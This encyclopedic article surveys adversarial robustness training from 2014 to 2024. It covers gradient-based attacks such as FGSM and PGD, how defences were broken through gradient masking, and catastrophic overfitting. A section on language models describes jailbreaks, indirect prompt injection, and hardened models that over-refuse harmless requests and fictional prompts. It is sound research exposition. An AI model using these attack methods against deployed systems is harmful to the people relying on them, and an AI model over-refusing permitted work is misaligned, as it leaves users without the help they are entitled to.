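# When training an AI model to resist attacks narrows what it can be trusted to do

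## What robustness training does and how it can narrow a model

Robustness training, or hardening, is training meant to keep an AI model's behaviour correct when its inputs change or when an attacker chooses them. Developers apply it to image classifiers, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. In its best-known form, adversarial training, the developer searches for altered inputs on which the current model fails, trains the model to handle them, and searches again. Hardened models usually resist the attacks they trained on, but the effects on the rest of their behaviour are harder to predict. Some have become less accurate on ordinary inputs, begun to refuse harmless requests, or remained open to attacks only slightly different from those in training. Others have improved at tasks the training didn't cover.

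### Adversarial examples and threat models

The field grew out of a finding about image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a change a person would hardly notice could make a network mislabel an image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input designed to make a model err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that the classifier labels correctly and an altered copy that it labels wrongly, though the two look identical to a person.

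In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label a network gave an image by altering the pixels by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They attributed this to the way a network multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by the same amount, the total rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel.

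The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, mentions altered images that caused classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles to drive into oncoming lanes.

No defence can hold against an attacker who can do anything. If an attacker replaces the panda with a bus, the model's label will change, and it should, because the image now shows a bus. A defence therefore needs a threat model, which is the stated set of changes or powers that the defender assumes an attacker has. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals (any wrong label or a particular one), knowledge (full access to the model or only its answers) and capabilities (how far the input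 may change).

For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a limit on how far the altered image can be from the original. All the images within that distance make up an ℓp ball, where p specifies how distance is measured. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers that run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps.

- An ℓ∞ limit caps the largest single change. At the usual setting of 8/255, the attacker may shift every number in the image by up to 8 steps.
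- An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At 0.5, the attacker may move one number halfway across the scale, or all of them by about 2 steps.
- An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of the changes. At 12, the attacker may swing twelve numbers from one end of the scale to the other, or nudge all 3,072 by about one step.

These balls overlap, but none of them contains the others. Shifting every number by 8 steps stays within the ℓ∞ limit above but is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Moving a single number by half its range stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. So a model can resist every attack within one ball and still fail in another. Real attackers need not respect any of these limits, and Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness inside a ball does not imply robustness to realistic threats. They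 argue that it is still worth studying because a model that fails even there will almost certainly fail in the wider world too.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

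Here x is an input from the data D, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part of the formula is the maximum loss that any allowed change can cause for a given input. The outer part minimizes the average of these worst losses by adjusting the model. Ordinary training is the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

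S and D determine what the model learns to withstand. A change outside S, or a kind of input missing from D, adds nothing to the average, so the formula does not reward the model for handling it.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an ℓ∞ limit goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the original image.
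2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse.
3. Move every number one small step in the harmful direction.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds the limit, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train the model on the result with the original label.

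In symbols, with step size α and projection Π, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8. Seven such steps could move a pixel value 14 levels from its starting point, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the limit. This method requires seven extra gradient computations for every training image.

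To test whether PGD finds the true worst case, the team restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, so the team conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This evidence covers only gradient-based search, and there may be worse changes that gradients do not lead to. The test also does not guard against gradient masking, in which a defence hides the signal an attack algorithm follows but leaves the model's errors in place.

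### Clean and robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 unmodified test images correctly, and 50 of those stay correct under every change the threat model allows. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 50%. For each of the other 45 images, at least one allowed change makes the classifier give a wrong label. One such change is enough for the image to count as an error in robust accuracy, even if the classifier labels it correctly under all the others.

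Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Testers instead run the strongest attack they have and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly. If that attack breaks only 30 of the 45 vulnerable images, the reported figure is 65%, which is 15 points too high. A certificate is a proof that a model's output cannot change within a stated distance of a given input, so it does not depend on the attacker's skill.

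To reduce guesswork, *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for hardened image classifiers, uses a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, each designed against one defence, because a defence can become fitted to AutoAttack as to any other test.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% after training against PGD. The PGD-trained network got 50.0% right under the seven-step attack used in its training and 45.8% under a twenty-step version. Later models do much better. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for the same ℓ∞ limit has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

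### The same idea in language models

A language model has no single correct label to protect. Its developers train it to refuse requests for harmful help, and attackers try to get around the refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt a user uses to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The user may be innocent in a prompt injection, where someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or other material the model reads, to divert it from the user's task. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection.

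Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, show how the formula applies to language models. The change δ is made to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The inner search finds a change that makes a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely, and training then adjusts the model to do the opposite. The set S carries over less well, because a request in the past tense or in another language can mean the same as the original but share hardly any words with it, so a small ball around the original request will miss it.

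The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues take 100 harmful requests, sample several answers to each under each attack, and have a separate model score the answers for harm from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a success. Such rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes of AI systems that act in the physical world.

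### How hardening can narrow a model

Hardening a model against some inputs may make it more vulnerable to others. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, hardened the language model Llama 3.1 8B against reworded harmful requests. On one test set, the share of translated requests it refused then fell from 92% to 77%. This is a modest example, since the share rose from 54% to 69% on a second test set.

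Lost capability is easier to document. Bunzel compared 186 hardened image classifiers with the best ordinary ones and found that the hardened ones were less accurate on unattacked images, by 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the threat model. Part of that gap comes from older or weaker designs, and it shrinks to between 3.5 and 17.5 points when the ordinary models have the same or a similar design. In language models, the loss often appears as over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless requests.

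In cases of false confidence, people believe more about a model than the test supports, though the model itself may be no worse than before. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke it with new attacks that succeeded every time.

One model can show several of these problems at once. Hu and colleagues applied an existing hardening method to the language model Llama 3 8B. The success rate of a well-known attack, which appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt, fell from 39% to 4%. An attack that uses more natural prompts, sampled from a second language model, still succeeded 88% of the time, down from 98%. The model's compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, dropped from 66.0% to 46.4%, while its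 score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. A developer who checked only the first attack and MMLU would have concluded that the hardening worked and had no side effects.

### How hardening can broaden a model

There are also serious reasons to expect robustness training to make a model more widely useful. If a classifier relies on faint patterns that a tiny change to the input can reverse, training against such changes should push it towards sturdier features. Those features may also help on inputs that no attacker has altered. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) review studies in which the internal representations of networks trained this way seem closer to human intuitions, and describe attempts to use such networks for purposes other than security. They treat the resemblance to human perception as a promising hypothesis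 that still needs confirmation.

In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits using adversarial examples, and its error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version got 17.9% of altered digits wrong, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Its weights were also easier for a person to interpret. Training on random noise of the same size left the error on altered digits between 86% and 91%, so the protection came from training on changes chosen to cause errors. The gain on ordinary digits was small, though, and the task was easy.

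Newer work on language models gives more support to the optimistic view. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, train a model under attack to behave as it would on the original prompt. They report lower attack success than earlier defences, little loss in multiple-choice accuracy, and a model that can still refuse after it has begun to comply. Steady multiple-choice scores are weak evidence that nothing else was lost, given what happened to Llama 3. But Hu and colleagues also found that training on a much wider range of harmful prompts helped. The share of requests on which at least one of their attacks succeeded fell from 88% to 36%, while compliance on XSTest was the same 46.4% as under the narrower method.

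The model from *CHASE* is harder to classify. Its average harmfulness score fell by 43.2% on five attacks that Markasserithodi and colleagues had kept out of training. When they repeated the training with examples from a single known attack, the score fell by 28.6%, so the more varied training taught the model something that carried over to new attacks. Yet the model complied with only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and with 8% of those set in games or fiction, although it refused none of 100 everyday requests. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. According to the researchers, the model had learned to react to the framing of a request rather than its intent. Many jailbreaks use fictional framing, so the same habit would help the model resist unfamiliar attacks but also make it refuse harmless stories.

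A lower attack success rate is compatible with either outcome. What evidence would show whether hardening has broadened a particular model or narrowed it?

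## 2014 to 2018: defences that stopped only the attack they were trained on

Researchers tested the first adversarially trained networks mainly with the attack used in training. A good score could mean that a network had become hard to fool in general, or only that it resisted that one attack. Between 2014 and 2018, other attacks broke many of the defences that had scored well.

### Training on a one-step attack

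Goodfellow and colleagues designed their attack for speed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full limit ε in the harmful direction:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

This single step would find the image with the highest loss in the ℓ∞ ball if the loss were linear in the pixels, but for a real network it is an approximation. In training, the team gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM copy, and recomputed the copies as the network changed.

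FGSM seemed strong enough to train against. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, it fooled a simple classifier on 99.9% of test images at ε = 0.25. Training against it also removed most of a network's errors on attacked digits, with no loss on ordinary ones. But in another of the team's results, an attacker who could inspect the hardened network did slightly worse than one working from the original network, when the better-informed attacker should have done better. FGSM images computed on the hardened network fooled it 17.9% of the time, while those computed on the original network fooled it 19.6% of the time.

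### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied one-step training to Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs from the large ImageNet collection into a thousand categories. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones.

This happened because FGSM uses the correct label to choose the direction of the change. The change is simple and predictable, so a network can learn to recognize it and infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when it is attacked without that label. When they went back to the 2014 MNIST network, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3.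 These were too few to stand out among the errors the attack caused, so nobody had noticed the leaking.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, so the team trained its main network with a one-step attack that pushed each image towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. At a limit of 8/255, accuracy under this attack rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. But when the same attack took many small steps, the trained network classified only 3.0% of images correctly, barely more than the 1.8% for a network without this training. Label leaking cannot explain this failure, because the training attack did not use the true label.

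Training with a single value of ε also narrowed the protection, making networks robust only to changes of that size. The team therefore drew ε at random for each image.

### How one-step training masks the gradient

Multi-step attacks computed on one network often failed on another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore expected their network to hold up against attackers who could not inspect it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that it did not. They measured the share of 10,000 test images that each attack made the network misclassify, at a limit of 16/256:

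| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Hardened Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps, computed on the network itself | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The explanation is gradient masking, which one-step training can produce as follows:

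1. The training attack computes the gradient at the original image and takes one large step in the direction it indicates.
2. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss at the image where that step ends.
3. One way to lower this loss is to classify every image in the ball correctly. Another is to bend the loss surface close to the original image, so that the gradient there leads to an image that is easy to classify.
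4. Once the surface has bent, the training attack rarely causes an error. The measured loss is low, and nothing in the training objective works to undo the bend.
5. Harmful images remain elsewhere in the ball. An attacker can still reach them by starting slightly away from the original image, by using another network's gradient or by taking many steps.

Tramèr and colleagues compared the one-step attack with an iterative one to see how much damage the one-step attack missed. It reached 19% of the loss that the iterative attack reached on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the hardened network. The hardened network's gradient was larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), but it had become a poor indicator of which changes to the input would do the most damage. As the table shows, a random step followed by a gradient step did more harm than two gradient steps.

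One-step attack images computed on the hardened network were also less effective against other networks. They fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images computed on the ordinary version. Training had made the attack itself worse, because the images should have remained just as effective elsewhere if the network had only learned to classify the original kind of attack image.

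Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way was over 90% accurate against the new attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. The team had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the attack images from other, fixed networks. Training cannot weaken those images by distorting the network's own loss surface. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under attacks transferred from networks not used in training fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error on unaltered images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. An attacker with full access to the network could still defeat it about as easily as before.

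### What PGD training changed

Mądry and colleagues still generated attacks against the network being trained, but made them much stronger by replacing FGSM's single step with PGD's repeated steps. For comparison, they also trained networks on FGSM images and found that, at large ε, these networks had no resistance to PGD.

On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, their PGD-trained network had 98.8% clean accuracy. It scored 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. An ordinary network scored 6.4% under FGSM. CIFAR-10 was much harder, but accuracy still fell gradually as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks had dropped from 74.5% to 3.0%. The CIFAR-10 network scored 46.8% under an attack not used in training, which had a different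 loss function taken from Carlini and Wagner.

This robustness required larger networks. Small ones trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image.

The MNIST result depended heavily on the chosen limit, since accuracy fell sharply just above 0.3. The network seemed to do well under ℓ2 attacks, even when the changes were large enough to confuse a person, but tests by other researchers soon cast doubt on this.

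Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, used an attack that keeps the total change small but lets individual pixels change a lot. They created the attack images using three ordinary networks, then tested them on the hardened one. The attack succeeded 94.5% of the time with an average total change of 34, equal to turning 34 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white. PGD without the 0.3 limit succeeded 99.9% of the time but needed a total change of about 270. Sharma and Chen thought their images looked less distorted, but the examples they showed came from a milder setting that succeeded only 39.9% of the time.

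These attacks exceeded the 0.3 limit, so they do not contradict Mądry and colleagues' claim, but they show that the limit was a poor measure of what a person would notice. PGD images within the limit had visible noise and still failed to fool the network, while images far outside it could look cleaner. Schott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, also found the network vulnerable outside its ℓ∞ limit.

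MNIST may be part of the reason. Nearly all its pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding each pixel to the nearer value removes almost any change of up to 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that this rounding makes a network about as robust to such changes as adversarial training does. Rounding does not protect against an attacker who pushes a few pixels past the halfway point.

PGD training can also mask gradients. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that MNIST networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks mask the gradients that attacks under other distance measures need. A network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together appeared to resist all three, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%.

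### Nine defences at one conference

Other defences masked gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. The papers argued that the defences would withstand an attacker with full access, but none proved it. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's term for designs that deny the attacker a usable gradient. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model each paper had set.

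The seven defences blocked the gradient in different ways. Some put a step with no usable gradient in front of the classifier, and the team replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others changed the image or the network at random, so the team averaged the gradient over many random draws. One defence, which randomly resized and padded images, had kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack but fell to 0% under the team's. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each image first, fell from a reported 46% to 9%. The team only partly broke Defense-GAN, a similar method for MNIST, with an attack that succeeded on 45% of images.

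Adversarial training can lose its benefit when the attack used in training is weak. This happened with thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the designers' attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. PGD training without the encoding gave 47% at the same limit on pixel changes.

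They also listed signs that a defence may be masking gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attackers without access to the network do better than attackers with full access.
- Attacks fail on some images even with no limit on the change.
- Random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

The hardened Inception network had shown one of these signs in 2017, when images computed on another network fooled it more often than one-step images computed on the network itself. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover every case.

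### Catastrophic overfitting

Since PGD training is slow, researchers kept returning to the one-step method. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it could work if each FGSM step started from a random point in the ball. Small differences in the set-up decided whether it did. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
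|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The one-step method reached 45% accuracy against PGD attacks after about 6 minutes of training, while the original PGD training recipe took about 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the time saved came from general ways to speed up training, since PGD training with the same improvements took 17 minutes.

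In the runs that ended at zero, the network first became fairly robust. Then, within a couple of passes through the training data, its accuracy under PGD collapsed while it continued to resist FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The collapsed networks were as accurate on clean images as the robust ones, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that accuracy under FGSM jumped on test images as well as training images at the moment of collapse, so the network had overfitted to the attack rather than memorized its training data. The paper also found the effect with another training attack.

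Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the original image moves almost every pixel by exactly the limit, up or down, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A step of 16/255 from a random start also moves every pixel to the limit. When the researchers attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the changes that fooled it tended to fall between zero and the limit, where it had not been trained.

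Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving a network every 100 batches of images. Between two saved copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. By then the training attack had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on ordinary images. Pan also moved the network's weights gradually from a robust version to a collapsed one. The network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, so minimising the loss did little to steer training back towards the robust weights.

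Most remedies either detect the collapse or vary the training attack. Wong and colleagues checked accuracy under PGD on a small batch and stopped training when it dropped. With this early stopping, the FGSM run in the table's first row reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed checking every 20 batches and switching temporarily to PGD training whenever a collapse is detected. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, varied the attack's starting points and treated images differently according to their loss.

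Pan's method resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD falls. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, and the networks trained with it averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. The PGD check also has to be strong enough to detect a collapse. In one collapsing network, robust accuracy was 86% under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD broke the network.

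### Optimising the attack inside the training loop

By 2018, many researchers had concluded that a developer should search at every training update for the changes that do the most harm to the current network. The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not break support this view. Both were forms of adversarial training. The first was the PGD method, and the second computed its multi-step attacks on an earlier network and used only one-step attacks on the network in training. At a limit of 0.015, the second kept about 15% accuracy, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

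Wong and colleagues later showed that the training attack can be weak, as long as its examples cover the whole range of allowed changes. They still needed PGD to identify which of their networks had collapsed. Athalye and colleagues had argued that every new defence should face an attack designed against it. Later researchers developed this idea into rules for adaptive testing and applied it to language-model defences in 2025.

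## 2018 to 2024: whether resistance to attack must cost ordinary accuracy

PGD training produced networks that resisted attacks beyond the one used in training, but they made more mistakes on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on such images. Some researchers argued that this kind of loss may be unavoidable in a robust network. Others attributed it to small datasets and immature training methods.

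### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD at several ℓ∞ limits. Clean accuracy fell as the limit grew:

| Limit in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
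| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Adding ordinary images to the training raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. At 8/255, an even mix of ordinary and attacked images gave 84.72% clean accuracy and 37.56% robust accuracy.

To show that a trade-off can be unavoidable, the team constructed a simple task. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The first feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
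- Each of the other d features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature does so only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time because most of the noise cancels. An ordinary classifier therefore relies on the weak features. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so that their average gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the first feature, which is always +1 or −1.

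The theorem shows that any classifier for this task with clean accuracy of at least 1−δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1−p) against this attacker. In the proof, the attacker makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. An attacked input whose first feature is right therefore looks like an unattacked input of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier has to treat the two alike, so it cannot be right about both.

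Let a be the classifier's error rate on unattacked inputs whose first feature is wrong, and b its error rate on those whose first feature is right. Its overall clean error is (1−p)a + pb, which is at most δ. Under attack, it is right only as often as it is wrong on the matching unattacked inputs, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; pa + (1-p)b \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big[(1-p)a + pb\big] \;\le\; \frac{p\,\delta}{1-p}$$

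The second step uses the fact that p is at least one half. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, which corresponds to 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% on both measures, so lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% can raise robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%.

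More data cannot remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the exact probabilities. But the theorem assumes that no robust feature is perfect (p is below 1) and that the attacker is strong enough to reverse all the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues found some signs of this structure in real images. When they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, the ordinary one gave weight even to pixels with almost no relation to the label, while the hardened one ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain threshold. As they let an ordinary classifier use more of the weaker pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

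### Whether image classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image datasets allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. After they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance in three other datasets was also more than twice the limit.

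Suppose that every possible image of one class is at least 2r away from every possible image of any other. A classifier can then choose the class nearest to each image. A cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from the others. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cat class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

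This proves that a robust classifier exists, but using it would require knowing every possible image of each class. Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the datasets, and they acknowledge that the measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new ones. Samples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same separation test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of them, which is fifty times the shift the attacker needs. Wide gaps between sampled images therefore do not rule out the theorem's conflict between robustness and accuracy.

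The team's experiments are stronger evidence against the training methods. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. Under attack, the figures fell to about 93% and 43.51%. The researchers then combined dropout with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes the network for changing its output under attack. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorization. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, so part of the accuracy loss remained. Dropout was less useful on CIFAR-10, where it slightly lowered the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network.

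### How much data robustness needs

A large gap between training and test images suggests a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can need far more examples than ordinary accuracy. In their main example, the inputs of two classes cluster around opposite points, θ and −θ, in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ has a size of about 1, and the noise in each coordinate of an input can be as large as a small multiple of d^(1/4). The learner multiplies each example by its label, averages the results and uses the average as its weights. The numbers then work out roughly as follows:

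1. With a single example, the score that separates the classes is about d. Most of the noise cancels when the classifier adds up the coordinates, so one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy.
2. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by ε times the total size of the weights. Most of that size is noise from the one example, so the damage is about εd^(5/4). For large d this exceeds the score.
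3. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The damage becomes small enough when n is around ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that every learning method needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples for robustness, so no method can do much better. If the number of coordinates grows a hundredfold, this requirement grows roughly tenfold, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. With enough data, a learner can be both accurate and robust on this task, unlike on the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

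The result depends on the kind of data. In a second example, where every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each feature needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. This helps explain why MNIST, with its nearly black-and-white pixels, was so much easier than CIFAR-10.

In the team's own CIFAR-10 experiment, a network learned to classify its training images almost perfectly under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. On SVHN, adding training images stopped improving clean accuracy well before it stopped improving robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to getting robust classifiers to generalize, and stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

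Robust overfitting occurs when further training improves a network on attacked training images but no longer helps on attacked test images. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network fits one attack. A network with robust overfitting can fail on new images, even under the attack it trained on. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies in 2020 and, according to Yang and colleagues, found that only stopping the training early helped, and only to a degree.

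### A cost even when a perfect predictor exists

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more easily than lost clean accuracy, because adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples, and it is unclear why these would make a network worse on ordinary images. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, reasoned that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, since people can classify the attacked images. They showed that adding correct examples can still reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

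A small example of their argument is a learner that predicts a number from three inputs. The true rule gives the first input a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The only training example has zeros for these two inputs, so it contains no information about their weights. The learner uses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. Adding a correct example in which the first two inputs are 1 and the third is 0 changes both weights to 0.5, the smallest values that fit. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away.

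Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies. If the average square of the first input is 1 and that of the second is 9, and the two are uncorrelated, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. A perfect rule existed and both examples were correct, but many rules fit them, and training that favors small weights produced a bad one. With enough varied examples, only the perfect rule fits, and the increase in error disappears.

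The proof covers linear prediction without noise and assumes that an attack never changes the correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the team used more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that with few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and lowered it only as the dataset grew. Both patterns fit a 2020 analysis by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss. In that analysis, the gap under weak attacks first widens with more data and then closes, but it never closes under attacks strong enough to change the true answer.

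Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the cost with robust self-training, a method from earlier work:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with a loss that rewards correct answers on the original images and on attacked copies.

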